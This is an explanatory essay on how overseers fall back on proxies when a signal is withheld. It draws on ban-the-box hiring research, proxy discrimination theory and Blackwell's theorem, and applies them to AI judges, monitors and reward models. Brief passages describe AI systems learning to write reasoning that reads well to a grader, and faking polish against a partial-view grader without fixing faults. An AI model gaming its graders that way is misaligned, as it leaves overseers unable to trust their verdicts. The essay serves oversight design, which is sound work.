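# When withholding information from an overseer makes it rely on worse proxies

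## What an overseer does when a relevant fact is hidden

Since March 2015, New Jersey law has barred employers filling entry-level jobs from asking applicants about criminal convictions until after the first interview. Employers may care about the answer as much as before, and they still have to choose whom to interview. The application form still shows a name, address, school and work history. Some of these details correlate with having a criminal record, so an employer who wants to know can guess from them.

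The same thing can happen to any overseer, meaning any person or system that judges another's work or conduct and whose verdict has consequences. When a rule, redaction or design choice withholds information (the withheld signal), the overseer still has to decide, and it may rely more on what it can still see. The best-known evidence comes from hiring. This is now a practical problem in artificial intelligence too, because developers use language models to check other models' output, and those checkers often see only part of what they judge.

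### Ban-the-box laws

Rules like New Jersey's are called ban-the-box laws, after the box that applicants ticked if they had a conviction. Hawaii had one in 1998, but the organised movement dates from 2004. By the Ban the Box Campaign's own account, All of Us or None, a civil rights movement of formerly incarcerated people and their families, started the campaign after community meetings identified job and housing discrimination as major obstacles to life after prison. The campaign targeted public employers first. By October 2021 the National Employment Law Project (NELP), an advocacy group, counted 37 states and over 150 cities and counties with such a policy. Fifteen of the states also applied it to private employers.

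These laws delay the question but don't abolish it. Agan and Starr (2016), who report a field experiment on the laws in *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Statistical Discrimination*, explain that New Jersey employers may run a check at any time after the first interview, while those in New York City must first make a conditional offer. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg describes looser versions, such as Colorado's, under which the employer may ask once the applicant has submitted the initial application.

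Advocates expected employers to find it harder to reject someone over an old conviction after meeting them. They also expected the laws to narrow the racial gap in employment, since criminal records are much more common among black Americans. Agan and Starr cite an estimate that 25% of the black population has a felony conviction, compared with 6% of everyone else.

### Judging by the group

The same two figures show how the policy could backfire. Suppose an employer wants to avoid people with felony convictions, cannot ask about them, and knows only those figures. The employer's best guess is a 25% chance of a conviction for a black applicant and a 6% chance for anyone else. If the employer acts on that difference, it puts the three in four black applicants who have no conviction at a disadvantage. When the box was on the form, they could tick "no", and the employer could then learn nothing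 more about their record from their race. Noah Zatz, a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, points out in a post for the blog OnLabor that a record check confirms who has no record as well as who has one.

Economists call this statistical discrimination, which means judging an individual by the real or supposed average of the group to which he or she belongs. The theory goes back to the early 1970s. The employer in the example could have the group's figures badly wrong and still behave the same way. Agan and Starr point out that the theory requires only that the information be costly to get. Under a ban-the-box law, an employer who waits for the background check has to pay for interviews, and perhaps make a tentative offer, before learning that it would have rejected the candidate at the start.

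Statistical discrimination by race is illegal in American hiring even when the generalisation is accurate. (In a 1978 case about pensions, the Supreme Court refused to let an employer rely on the well-founded prediction that women live longer than men.) Zatz therefore thinks that critics of ban-the-box laws blame the wrong party. He compares employers who profile by race when they cannot check records to hostage-takers, and argues that the right response is to keep the ban and punish the profiling. He concedes that enforcement against subjective hiring decisions is weak, and that lawmakers may have to plan for profiling that nobody will stop. His argument is about blame, however, and does not change the prediction about how employers will behave.

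### Proxies and substitution

A proxy is a visible feature that an overseer uses in place of something it cannot see, because the two are correlated. For example, a lending algorithm that ignores race may turn down applicants who attended a particular high school, and a promotion algorithm that ignores sex may penalise employees who take more paternity leave (Fagan, 2025, *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions*).

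In Fagan's examples, the hidden attribute is legally protected and the proxy seems innocuous. Ban-the-box laws reverse this, since they hide the criminal record and the proxy is race. In *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, a survey of the term's meanings, Tschantz (2022) remarks that the mathematics is the same in both directions, though intuitions often flip.

Tschantz also distinguishes between being a proxy and being used as one. Zip code is a proxy for race in lending if the two are correlated, whereas saying that a credit-scoring model uses zip code as a proxy for race is a claim about how the model computes its scores. Proxy substitution requires more than correlation or use. The overseer must rely more heavily on the proxy because a better signal is missing.

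An auditor can check whether a statistical model is substituting a proxy for a withheld signal by fitting the model with and without the signal and comparing the proxy's weight. If the weight is higher without the signal, the model was using the proxy as a substitute; if it barely changes, the model was using the proxy for some other reason. The check can mislead when two features carry the same information, because some fitting methods split the weight evenly between them when both are present and put all of it on one when the other is removed. Deciding which feature substitutes for the other then requires knowledge of the subject. Even so, the comparison captures what the definition requires, and a study that looks only at overseers from whom the signal is hidden cannot establish substitution.

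### AI systems as overseers

An AI judge is a language model used to grade or check another system's output. Teams use AI judges because a deployed system can produce in seconds an amount of text that takes experts substantial effort to annotate. According to *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026), a general-purpose judge is given the user's prompt and the answer, sometimes with a rubric (a list of grading criteria) or a reference answer. Judges that check an answer against its sources are also given the retrieved passages or the original document. Standard templates have no place for the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the policy the system was meant to follow, or the tools it called. Such a judge could pass a customer-service reply as polite and complete even though company policy, which the judge was never shown, ruled out the refund it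 promised. Without the source material, meaning the documents, instructions and facts that an output was supposed to respect, a judge can assess only how the output looks and whether it fits the judge's existing knowledge.

A monitor watches an AI system in use and flags suspect behaviour. It usually reads a log of what the system did, such as the messages it sent and the commands it ran. Only some monitors also get the reasoning trace, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers or acts. Parts of the log may also be missing because personal data was redacted or because the full log was too long for the monitor to process.

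A reward model scores a system's outputs during training, and the system learns to produce outputs that score well. The reward model usually receives a prompt and a response and returns a number. It commonly has no independent record of whether the claims in the response are true, or whether anyone ran the code described as tested.

An outside evaluator is an organisation, separate from the developer, that tests a model or reviews the developer's claims about its safety. It can normally query the model and read the documents the developer chooses to share. Developers commonly withhold the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained network), the training data and some of the internal evidence behind their claims. How much more an evaluator sees depends on its agreement with the developer.

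### Reasons for withholding

Privacy can justify hiding information that would plainly help. Grgić-Hlača, Gummadi and colleagues (2018), in *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, examined COMPAS, a commercial tool that some American judges use to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending. Its questionnaire asks whether the defendant used heroin, cocaine, crack or meth as a juvenile. The answer may be predictive, but a person can still believe that a court should not ask. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues treat privacy, relevance and reliability as separate reasons to object to using information, following the law of evidence, which excludes what the police find in an illegal search. Their example of doubtful reliability is another COMPAS question, which asks whether a hungry person has a right to steal. A respondent might doubt that a questionnaire can measure such an attitude.

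Commercial secrecy differs because it protects the party under review. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019) observe in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* that firms selling prediction software to government agencies do not want to publish its detailed workings, because they fear this would make their intellectual property less valuable. An AI developer has the same motive when it redacts material for an outside evaluator.

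Information is also left out because collecting or processing it takes resources, often without anyone deciding to hide it. In *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018) give several reasons why decision rules end up with few variables, including the expense of collecting data and the difficulty of fitting and explaining complicated rules. For an AI judge, the main constraint is computing time, which increases with the length of the input.

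Blinding means deliberately hiding a feature that someone thinks will bias the overseer. For example, an employer might remove the names from résumés, or a researcher comparing two chatbots might not tell the judge which company built each one. Blinding does not always work. Tschantz notes that machine learning can often recreate a hidden attribute from the remaining ones, a failure known as leakage.

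The last common reason for withholding information is that those being observed may learn to please the overseer. *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022) argues that the more an algorithm relies on a piece of information, the more incentive people have to manipulate it, which makes it less informative. A decision-maker might therefore become more accurate by deliberately relying on it less. In AI training, the same logic supports keeping the reasoning trace from the reward model. A system rewarded for how its reasoning reads could learn to write reasoning that reads well, making the trace less useful to a monitor.

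### Relevant, biasing, or both

People who argue about withholding information often have different situations in mind. Sometimes the hidden item is relevant to the decision, like the passages that an answer was supposed to summarise, and any proxy the overseer uses instead will be a poorer guide. In other cases the item is irrelevant but biasing, like the name on a résumé or the brand of the chatbot that wrote an answer. Hiding it then removes a source of error and has no downside, provided the overseer can't work it out from other information.

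Many pieces of information are both relevant and biasing. Kleinberg and colleagues describe a firm where half of the salespeople are women. Its managers rate the men informatively but, out of prejudice, give every woman the lowest possible rating. The paper also imagines a city where half of all arrests of black residents are false, so a count of past arrests reflects both a person's conduct and that of the police. Reasoning traces may be both relevant and biasing too, since a trace can show what a system was trying to do and can contain a persuasive case for letting it pass.

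Much of the dispute over ban-the-box laws is about whether a criminal record is relevant to hiring or biases it. An employer who screens on it presumably thinks it relevant. Supporters of the laws think that employers overreact to it. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal job-discrimination law, already tells employers to weigh the gravity of the offence, the time since and the nature of the job, and not to reject everyone with a record. On that view the record is both relevant and biasing, and delaying when employers see it is meant to reduce the bias while still letting them consider it.

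Relevance also depends on what else the overseer can see. In the model Kleinberg and Mullainathan use, an applicant's group makes no difference to his or her quality once all the other features are known, but the disadvantaged group has fewer members with the strongest features. Suppose a college stops reading application essays. Disadvantaged students with excellent essays lose their chance to show talent, which is the harm Kleinberg and Mullainathan stress. Their assumptions also imply that average quality will differ between the groups among applicants who now look identical on paper. An admissions officer therefore has a reason to use group membership as a proxy for quality, though it would be irrelevant if the officer had read the essays.

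### From employers to algorithms

Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Cass Sunstein made an early attempt to apply the hiring evidence to algorithms. They ask the reader to imagine two similar firms in the same local labour market. One announces that it will no longer collect criminal records, the other spends heavily on collecting detailed ones, and the reader is asked which is more likely to hire black applicants. They call the picture complicated, because suppressing one type of information can give decision-makers a reason to use another, in this case race. The studies they cite for this are of human employers.

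An algorithm can come to rely on a worse proxy without any prejudice, because training keeps whichever available inputs best predict the outcome. Suppose a firm records which high school each applicant attended but not how well they did there. American high schools remain highly segregated by race, and minority students on average attend worse ones. An algorithm trained on school names alone might therefore rank fewer minority applicants highly than one that also had individual results, because the second algorithm would pick out students who did well at a poor school.

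Hiding a fact can also prevent an overseer from correcting for a biased signal it already has. At the firm with the prejudiced managers, the ratings predict sales for the men, who are half of the staff, so an algorithm without access to gender applies one rule to everyone's ratings and underestimates the women. With access to gender and enough data, it would use the ratings for men and disregard them for women. This differs slightly from proxy substitution because the algorithm had the biased ratings all along.

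It is unclear from the argument alone how far any of this applies to language models. The algorithms that Kleinberg and colleagues discuss learn from past outcomes, so the weight on a proxy shifts when someone retrains them without the better signal. A reward model is similar because it also learns from its training examples. An AI judge, however, normally isn't retrained when information is withheld, so it is the same model with less to read. It might go by an answer's tone and polish, rely on its own general knowledge, or report that it cannot tell, which an employer with a vacancy to fill can't easily do. On the other hand, as Kleinberg and colleagues emphasise, anyone with access to an algorithm can change one characteristic of a case and run it again to see whether the decision changes, which nobody can do with a hiring manager.

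An overseer that loses a relevant signal may rely more on proxies than it did when it could see the signal, become less accurate without relying more on proxies, or decline to judge. If it does rely more on proxies, we also need to know how much worse its verdicts become, and for whom.

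## What theory predicts when a signal is removed

Suppose a reviewer receives 1,000 answers from many authors and must reject 200 of them. 150 of the 500 answers in plain prose contain a fault, compared with 50 of the 500 in polished prose. Authors who are careful with their facts tend to be careful with their prose too, though polish does not itself make an answer correct.

A reviewer with a reliable fault check rejects exactly the 200 faulty answers. Without the check, the reviewer can judge only by style. A plain answer has a 30% chance of being faulty and a polished one 10%, so the best available policy is to reject 200 plain answers. On average, that catches 60 faulty answers and rejects 140 sound ones. Rejecting 200 answers at random would catch 40 faulty ones on average.

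| What the reviewer uses | Faulty answers caught | Sound plain answers rejected (of 350) | Sound polished answers rejected (of 450) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault check | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| Style only | 60 | 140 | 0 |
| Neither | 40 | 70 | 90 |

Judging by style lets this reviewer catch 20 more flawed answers than guessing would. But it hurts careful authors who write plainly, because their sound answers now have a 40% chance of being rejected, compared with no chance for sound answers that are polished.

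### The arithmetic of a missing variable

Statisticians have a formula for how much weight a proxy gains when a better signal disappears. Suppose an analyst fits this equation to the verdicts of the reviewer who had the fault check:

verdict = *a* + *b* × plain + *c* × faulty

Here "verdict" is 1 for a rejection and 0 otherwise, "plain" is 1 for a plain answer, "faulty" is 1 for a faulty one, and *a*, *b* and *c* are the numbers that fit best. If the analyst then drops "faulty" and fits the equation again by least squares, the coefficient on "plain" becomes

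*b* + *c* × *d*

where *d* is the slope of the hidden signal on the proxy. In this case *d* is how much likelier a plain answer is to be faulty than a polished one.

The reviewer with the check ignored style, so *b* is 0 and *c* is 1. The slope *d* is 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20. The new coefficient is 0 + 1 × 0.20 = 0.20, and the refitted equation scores every plain answer 0.30 and every polished one 0.10. The proxy gains weight only if the hidden signal affected the verdict (*c* is not zero) and the proxy tracks that signal (*d* is not zero); otherwise its weight stays the same.

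The 0.20 understates the effect on plain authors, because a reviewer with a quota ranks the answers by score and rejects the highest-scoring ones. Even a tiny difference in score then means that every rejected answer is a plain one. If the fault rates had been 21% and 19%, the reviewer would still have rejected only plain answers, catching 42 faulty ones instead of 40 and discarding 158 sound ones.

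The formula also explains why an auditor can detect proxy substitution by fitting a model with and without the hidden signal, a comparison that Tschantz describes. In the example, the weight on plain style is 0 with the fault check and 0.20 without it, so all of that weight comes from substitution. If there were no quota, and the reviewer had a less reliable check and also disliked plain prose, it might reject 90% of faulty polished answers, 95% of faulty plain ones, 5% of sound plain ones and no sound polished ones. Then *b* would be 0.05 and *c* would be 0.90, and the coefficient without the check would be 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.20 = 0.23. An auditor comparing the two models would attribute 0.18 of this to the missing check and 0.05 to the reviewer's taste.

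Tschantz traces this view of proxies at least as far back as a report by the US Federal Trade Commission, which observed that a variable left in a model may partly stand in for race, ethnicity or income when those are omitted.

Substitution can also happen in ways the formula misses. Usually a proxy takes over because it correlates with the missing signal, a property Tschantz calls capacity. But a classifier might need only to reach a certain accuracy, and be able to do so with either of two unrelated features, one more expensive to collect. It would use the cheaper feature until someone banned it, then switch to the other. Here *d* is zero, so the formula predicts no change, even though the ban caused the switch. Conversely, some fitting methods use every feature that correlates with the outcome, so they would rely on a proxy whether or not the better signal was available.

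The formula also assumes that someone refits the equation, but people don't normally do this for an AI judge. The judge keeps the association between polish and correctness that it learned earlier, which may not match the 30% and 10% in the batch it is reading.

### Blackwell's theorem

The reviewer made 140 fewer catches after losing the fault check. The statistician David Blackwell proved in the early 1950s that an ideal decision-maker acting alone can never gain by losing information.

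His theorem compares sources of information. One source is more informative than another if somebody who had the first could produce the second by discarding or scrambling parts of it, without knowing the truth. A reviewer who has both the fault check and the style can imitate one who has only the style by ignoring the check. *Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers* (Iqbal and Rainforth, 2026) states that the more informative source does at least as well on average in every decision problem, whatever the decision-maker believed beforehand and however serious the mistakes are. This is almost obvious, since the decision-maker can always ignore what it doesn't need. The converse also holds, so a source that does at least as well in every problem must be more informative in this sense. In the example, catches rise from 40 with nothing to 60 with style and 200 with the check.

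The theorem also applies to discrimination. In the 1970s Edmund Phelps, and later Dennis Aigner and Glen Cain, showed that employers could pay two equally skilled groups differently without disliking either, if one group's test scores, references and other signals reveal less about skill. Escudé, Onuchic and colleagues (2022), in *Statistical Discrimination and Statistical Informativeness*, point out that Blackwell's theorem, with its terms relabelled, describes exactly when this happens.

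In their model, a firm assigns each worker the task that best fits its estimate of the worker's skill, and pays the value it expects the worker to produce. Suppose half the workers in each group are skilled. A simple task yields 10 from any worker, while a complex task yields 30 from a skilled worker and loses 10 with an unskilled one. If the firm knows exactly who is skilled in one group, it gives those workers the complex task and the rest the simple one, so average pay is 20. If it can't tell who is skilled in the other group, either task yields 10 on average, so average pay is 10.

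Escudé and colleagues call discrimination against a group systematic when no firm pays it more on average than the other group and at least one firm pays it less. Between equally skilled groups, this happens exactly when the other group's visible traits are more informative in Blackwell's sense. If the groups' traits differ but neither set is more informative, some firms will favour one group and some the other. The same pattern appears if firms must pay for interviews, because a firm interviews only when it expects to learn enough to cover the cost, so the group with less informative traits may never be interviewed.

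Among the 1,000 answers, the plain ones really are faulty more often, whereas Phelps's groups are equally good. Withholding a signal can therefore put a group at a disadvantage even if its members are no worse on average, provided the signal was the main way to tell how good each of them was. Bartik and Nelson apply this idea of relative precision to bans on employers' credit checks.

### Overseers that follow a fixed rule

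Blackwell's guarantee depends on the decision-maker choosing the best action again whenever its information changes. Iqbal and Rainforth analyze what happens when the decision-maker instead follows a fixed rule, such as a regulator's prescribed statistical test or a trained prediction model that nobody will update.

If there is again no quota, and each rejected sound answer and each accepted faulty one counts as one error, the best rule is to reject an answer only if it is more likely than not to be faulty. A stricter reviewer might reject any answer with more than a 25% chance of a fault. If it cannot see style, it gives every answer a 20% chance, so it accepts them all and makes 200 errors. If it can see style, it rejects all 500 plain answers, of which 350 are sound, and accepts the polished ones, of which 50 are faulty. It then makes 400 errors, twice as many, even though the information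 about style is accurate.

Iqbal and Rainforth give the exact condition under which more information never hurts a rule that depends only on the probability the evidence supports. The rule's expected loss, plotted against that probability, must be a concave curve, meaning that a straight line joining any two points on it never rises above it. The curve's shape matters because information spreads probabilities apart. Here it splits 20% into 10% and 30%, where the strict reviewer's error rates are 10% and 70%. These average 40%, which is worse than the 20% error rate at the original probability.

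A mixture of flawed rules can be safer than any one of them. If the same answers went to many reviewers whose thresholds were spread evenly between 0 and 100%, revealing style would lower average errors from 320 to 300. Iqbal and Rainforth show that this can happen when the evidence contains no information about which reviewer will read it.

For a frozen model, the kind of information can matter as much as the amount. In one experiment, a camera could measure a handwritten digit only roughly and had to choose where to use its limited precision. A classifier then named the digit. One classifier had trained mostly on sharp measurements of the tops of digits, and another mostly on sharp measurements of the bottoms. A measuring strategy tuned to one classifier gave worse results with the other, although the gap shrank as the available precision grew. An AI judge may likewise make poor use of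 evidence unlike its training data, even if that evidence would settle the matter for someone else.

### Limited attention

An overseer may skip the best evidence when something easier to process is available. Suppose the reviewer must run the fault check on the whole batch or not at all, and thinks it worth the effort only if it adds more than 150 catches. With style visible, the reviewer catches 60 faults without the check. The check would add 140, so the reviewer skips it. With style hidden, the reviewer would catch only 40 without the check. The check would now add 160, so the reviewer runs it. Hiding a weak but convenient proxy has raised the number of catches from 60 to 200.

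Lester, Persico and Visschers (2012), in *Information Acquisition and the Exclusion of Evidence in Trials*, use this sort of reasoning to explain why a common-law judge may exclude relevant evidence to make the verdict more accurate. In their model, processing evidence takes jurors effort, so the judge removes some of it to make them concentrate on items that prove more.

Inattention does not always justify withholding. Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei (2020), in *Optimal Attention Management*, study a well-meaning adviser and a reader who pays for everything he or she learns, and who can take in as much or as little of the material as desired. If there are only two possibilities to tell apart, such as faulty and sound, the adviser should always disclose everything. All the reader can do with the information is separate the one from the other, so there is no way to spend attention on the wrong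 question. (The reviewer above differs because style is free and the check comes as a single block.)

When there are three or more possibilities, the reader may work hard on a distinction that matters little. Lipnowski and colleagues give the example of a teacher preparing a student for an exam in which each statement is true, false or uncertain, and near misses earn partial marks. If attention takes fairly little effort, the teacher does best to present some of the true or false statements as uncertain. If it takes more, the teacher does best to present uncertain statements as leaning toward true or false. Either distortion leaves the student with fewer distinctions to learn, and learning those properly gives a better overall score.

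### Mistaken beliefs

The theorem also assumes that the decision-maker draws the correct conclusion from what it sees. *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules* (Whitmeyer, 2023) examines decision-makers that do not. In the paper's example, the decision-maker chooses between doing nothing, which yields 0, and acting, which gains 20 in one state of the world and loses 30 in the other. Acting is worthwhile only if the good state is at least 60% likely, and its initial probability is 50%.

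Suppose a favourable signal should raise the probability to about 56%, but the decision-maker overreacts, raises it to 62.5% and acts, losing about 1.9 on average each time. With no signal, the decision-maker would have done nothing and lost nothing. The harm from overreaction can grow without limit as the stakes rise.

Underreaction is milder, because a decision-maker who moves only part of the way towards the right conclusion never does worse with some information than with none. They can still do worse when given more information, however. Suppose they start at 50% and move only half as far as the evidence warrants. A signal that should move them to 75% moves them to 62.5%, which is enough to act on, and the average gain is 5. A more detailed signal splits that 75% into equal chances of 62.5% and 87.5%. When the signal points to 62.5%, they move only to 56% and wrongly decline to act,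 so the average gain falls to about 4.6.

Whitmeyer proves that these cases are part of a general pattern. He considers all updating rules that distort the correct conclusion in the same way wherever the evidence came from. Only undistorted updating ensures both that more information never hurts and that it strictly helps in some decision.

Supporters of ban-the-box laws who think employers overreact to criminal records can make this kind of argument. But employers may also hold exaggerated beliefs about race, and hiding records does not correct those.

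Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess (2021), in *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions*, model that problem for a person who makes decisions with an algorithm's help. If the algorithm decided alone, removing group membership from its inputs would force it to treat otherwise identical members of two groups alike. But a human who receives the algorithm's prediction can still see each person's group. If the human overestimates the gap between the groups, a prediction that ignores group membership corrects the human's estimate of the overall average but not of the gap.

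A reviewer of the 1,000 answers might believe that plain answers are 40 percentage points likelier to be faulty than polished ones, when the real difference is 20. If an algorithm reports only that 20% of the batch is faulty, the reviewer can accept that figure and still put the risk at 40% for plain answers and 0% for polished ones. If it instead reported 30% for plain answers and 10% for polished ones, the reviewer would have a reason to revise the gap. In the model, the human's updated belief is a weighted average of the old belief and the data, and the data get more weight as the sample behind the prediction grows. The result doesn't hold for someone so sure of the gap that no amount of data would change their mind.

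Gillis and colleagues also ran an experiment, whose results they call preliminary. They recruited 1,241 people online, who made 14,248 guesses about how others had done on a maths test. Participants saw each test-taker's age, gender and education, plus an average score for a group of earlier test-takers. Some saw an average for men and women together, and others saw the average for the test-taker's own gender. Women had scored higher than men, but participants who saw the combined average guessed on the whole that men had done better. Those who saw the separate averages rated men and women about equally.

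That matches the model's prediction, but the original gap seems to have come from participants misjudging how education relates to scores for each gender, and probably not from a belief that women are worse at maths. When Gillis and colleagues compared men and women with the same mix of ages and education, participants given the combined average rated them about equally, and those given separate averages rated women higher. The experiment does support the narrower point that group membership can still affect a decision after it is removed from the prediction.

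### Goals that differ from society's

Blackwell's theorem measures success by the decision-maker's own goals, which others may not share. The reviewer in the example wants to catch faults, and values style because it helps catch 20 more. A regulator might care more about treating sound answers alike. If the regulator could hide style as well, every sound answer would face the same 20% chance of rejection, instead of 40% for plain answers and none for polished ones. The regulator could reasonably accept 20 fewer catches in exchange. Restoring the fault check would be better still, since it catches every fault and rejects no sound answers.

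Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove a similar result in their model of advantaged and disadvantaged applicants. For any simplified scoring rule that lumps together applicants of different quality, there is a more complex rule that is at least as accurate and admits at least as many disadvantaged applicants at every admission rate. At some rates, the complex rule does strictly better on both counts. If the simple rule ignores group membership, adding group membership to it also raises accuracy but reduces the number of disadvantaged applicants admitted. Moving from random rejection to rejection by style has the same two effects.

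*Algorithm Design* (Liang, Lu and Mu, 2021) analyses a regulator who controls an algorithm's inputs while someone else designs the algorithm purely for accuracy. The regulator wants fewer errors for both groups and a small gap between their error rates. Regulators may weigh these aims differently, and they can ban an input or blur it, for instance by adding noise.

Whether a regulator should ban an algorithm from using group identity depends on the algorithm's other inputs. Liang and colleagues call those inputs group-balanced if the algorithm that is best for each group makes fewer errors on that group than on the other. If the inputs are group-balanced, a ban leaves every regulator they consider worse off. Inputs may not be group-balanced if, for example, hospitals keep more accurate records for rich patients than for poor ones. The best algorithm for poor patients may then still make fewer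 errors on rich ones, and some regulators could gain from a ban.

If the algorithm is allowed to use group identity, completely excluding any other input that would affect its decisions leaves every regulator worse off than suitably blurring that input. By this reasoning, a college that is allowed to consider race would never want to discard test scores altogether. If the law forbids considering race, dropping the scores can be the best choice for some regulators. Liang and colleagues also cite two earlier models of bans on affirmative action, in which colleges or employers turn to proxies for group identity and the outcome is less efficient and less equal. A regulator who bans an input therefore needs to know what the designer will use instead.

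### When the people being judged respond

So far the answers have stayed the same whatever the reviewer does. Suppose instead that authors discover plain answers are being rejected, and they all start polishing their prose without fixing any faults. All 1,000 answers now look alike, 200 are still faulty, and the reviewer is back to catching 40. The proxy was useful only while authors had no reason to fake it. An AI system in training against a grader with a partial view has the same incentive to fake the proxy.

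Hiding information can also make people more or less likely to become better at what the overseer wants. Patty and Penn (2022), in *Ban The Box?*, model an employer who cares only whether applicants are qualified. Each applicant first decides whether to become qualified, which is easy enough to be worthwhile for some people and too hard for others. A test then shows the applicant to be clearly qualified, clearly unqualified, or neither. The employer hires the clearly qualified, rejects the clearly unqualified, and must judge the rest by how common qualified applicants are. Applicants belong to either an advantaged group, in which more people can qualify easily, or a disadvantaged one. Patty and Penn think of the disadvantaged group as people with a felony conviction and the advantaged group as people without one. Banning the box hides each applicant's group from the employer.

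A numerical example shows how the ban can help everyone. Suppose the wage is 10, a qualified worker produces 20, and qualifying costs 4 for those who can do it cheaply. The test exposes 80% of unqualified applicants but confirms only 35% of qualified ones. Suppose also that 60% of the advantaged group and 20% of the disadvantaged group can qualify cheaply. The employer should then hire applicants with unclear results only if at least 23.5% of the pool it is considering can qualify cheaply.

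When the employer can see the group, it therefore turns down disadvantaged applicants with unclear results. A disadvantaged worker who qualified would have only a 35% chance of a job paying 10, an expected return of 3.5, which is less than the cost of 4. So none of them qualifies, and none is hired. When the group is hidden and the groups are equal in size, 40% of all applicants can qualify at low cost, and the employer hires everyone with an unclear result. Qualifying now guarantees the job, so the disadvantaged workers who can qualify at low cost do so. They gain, the employer makes a small profit on the disadvantaged group where it made none before, and advantaged workers are unaffected. Hiding the group lets the employer commit to hiring disadvantaged applicants with unclear results. It could not have promised this while it could see the group, because it would have been tempted to reject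 them.

Small changes to the example produce the other outcomes. If only 10% of the disadvantaged group could qualify cheaply, they would still gain from the ban, but the employer would lose money by hiring unqualified people. If disadvantaged applicants also made up four-fifths of the total, only 20% of all applicants could qualify cheaply, so the employer would refuse everyone with an unclear result. Nobody would then gain by qualifying, and hiring would stop. The employer and the advantaged workers would be worse off, and the disadvantaged workers would be no better off.

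For the employer to gain at the workers' expense, the test has to be better at confirming qualified applicants than at exposing unqualified ones. When the group is visible, the employer hires some advantaged applicants with unclear results, and a few who could easily qualify don't bother. If the ban makes it stop hiring on unclear results, they all have to qualify. The employer benefits and advantaged workers lose, while the disadvantaged are no worse off. (The formal statement of this result in the paper has the two sides' preferences the wrong way round; the proof and the later discussion give the version here.)

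| Effect of hiding the group | Example of conditions in Patty and Penn's model |
|---|---|
| Employer and workers gain | The test mainly exposes the unqualified; many applicants overall can qualify cheaply, and the disadvantaged group is not far behind |
| Employer and workers lose | The test mainly exposes the unqualified; few applicants overall can qualify cheaply |
| Workers gain, employer loses | The test is good at both tasks; many applicants overall can qualify cheaply |
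| Employer gains, workers lose | The test mainly confirms the qualified; few applicants overall can qualify cheaply |

In each row, "workers" means that at least one group gains or loses and the other is unaffected. Patty and Penn suggest that entry-level jobs tend to have tests of the exposing kind, because employers learn more from a missing diploma than from a diploma. They also find that the ban has no effect if the test is so poor that no one is rewarded for qualifying.

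The model holds wages fixed and, where there are several equilibria, considers only the one that is best for both sides. The employer also has no information from which to guess a hidden record, so the model isolates the effect of a ban on people's incentives and leaves out proxy substitution. Race enters only if one repeats the analysis separately for black and white applicants. An employer who could use race to guess at records could still treat the groups differently, which would weaken the commitment that makes hiding the record beneficial.

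## A field experiment on employers who could no longer see criminal records

Unlike the employer in Patty and Penn's model, real employers can try to guess a hidden record. When New Jersey and New York City extended ban-the-box laws to private employers in 2015, the economist Amanda Agan and the law professor Sonja Starr tested whether employers would rely on race instead. They sent about 15,000 fictitious job applications to real employers before and after each law took effect. Agan and Starr (2018) report in *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination* that white applicants to the affected employers received 7% more callbacks than similar black applicants before the laws and 43% more afterwards.

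### The applications

The applicants were all men aged about 21 or 22, seeking entry-level jobs with chain businesses, mostly restaurants and shops. In each period, a store was meant to receive one application from a black man and one from a white man, in random order and some time apart. Only the names indicated race. Agan and Starr took them from New Jersey birth records, in which 97% of people with a first and last name from the "black" list were black, and 92% of those with names from the "white" list were white. Work histories, neighbourhoods and high schools differed just enough to hide that the applications were related.

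Three other details varied at random, and each applicant had a 50% chance of each one: a felony conviction, a GED (a certificate that people can earn instead of a high school diploma), and a year out of work between his two previous jobs. The convictions were always for minor, nonviolent felonies such as shoplifting or drug possession. An employer could take a GED or a work gap as a hint of a criminal record, since prisons issued 13.6% of all GEDs in 2005 and a gap may mean time in custody.

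New Jersey's law took effect on 1 March 2015, and the applications there went out in February and again in May and June. New York City's law took effect on 27 October 2015, and the applications there went out between June and August and again between the end of November and March 2016. A callback meant a personal, positive reply by phone or email within eight weeks.

Before the laws took effect, only about 36% of the applications went to employers who asked about criminal records. Most of the other employers belonged to chains that didn't ask anywhere in the country. After the laws, 3.6% of application forms still had the question. The laws affected the 1,383 employers, in 71 chains, who removed it. Employers who had never asked served as a comparison group.

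### How employers used records they could see

Before the laws, employers who asked about criminal records relied on the answers. In *The Effect of Criminal Records on Access to Employment*, Agan and Starr (2017) looked at 2,655 applications to these employers from that period. Applicants without a conviction got callbacks 13.6% of the time, compared with 8.5% for those with one. Drug and property crimes reduced callbacks equally, although the researchers had expected employers to worry more about theft. The penalty was larger in restaurants (14.1% against 6.9%) than in shops (12.7% against 8.7%), but that difference could be chance.

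The same employers, those with the box, called back white and black applicants at nearly the same rate, 11.1% and 10.9%. Employers without the box called back 12.5% of white applicants and 9.4% of black ones. This pattern would be expected if employers who cannot see a record guess it from race, but chains that choose to ask about convictions may also differ from other chains in ways that affect how they treat black applicants. The change in the law allowed a better comparison.

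### The triple difference

Agan and Starr first subtract the black callback rate from the white one. This removes anything that affects both groups equally, such as a busy month for hiring. For employers that had the box before the law, they then subtract the gap before the law from the gap after it, which removes any lasting tendency of those employers to favour one group. Finally, they subtract the change in the gap at employers that never had the box. This removes the effect of anything other than the law that made employers in the area less willing to call back black applicants, since it should have widened the gap at these employers too.

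The figures below come from the published estimates for stores that received all four intended applications, one pair in each period. Autor's (2025) MIT lecture slides, *Crime, policy, and prejudice*, reproduce the tables.

| White lead in callback rate (percentage points) | Before the law | After the law | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employers who removed the box | 0.7 | 4.4 | +3.7 |
| Employers who never had it or kept it | 2.4 | 2.2 | −0.2 |
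| Triple difference | | | 3.9 |

The results are similar when every store is included. In the raw percentages from the 2016 draft, white applicants' lead rose from 0.8 to 4.0 points at affected employers and fell from 2.7 to 2.2 points at the others, a triple difference of 3.7 points.

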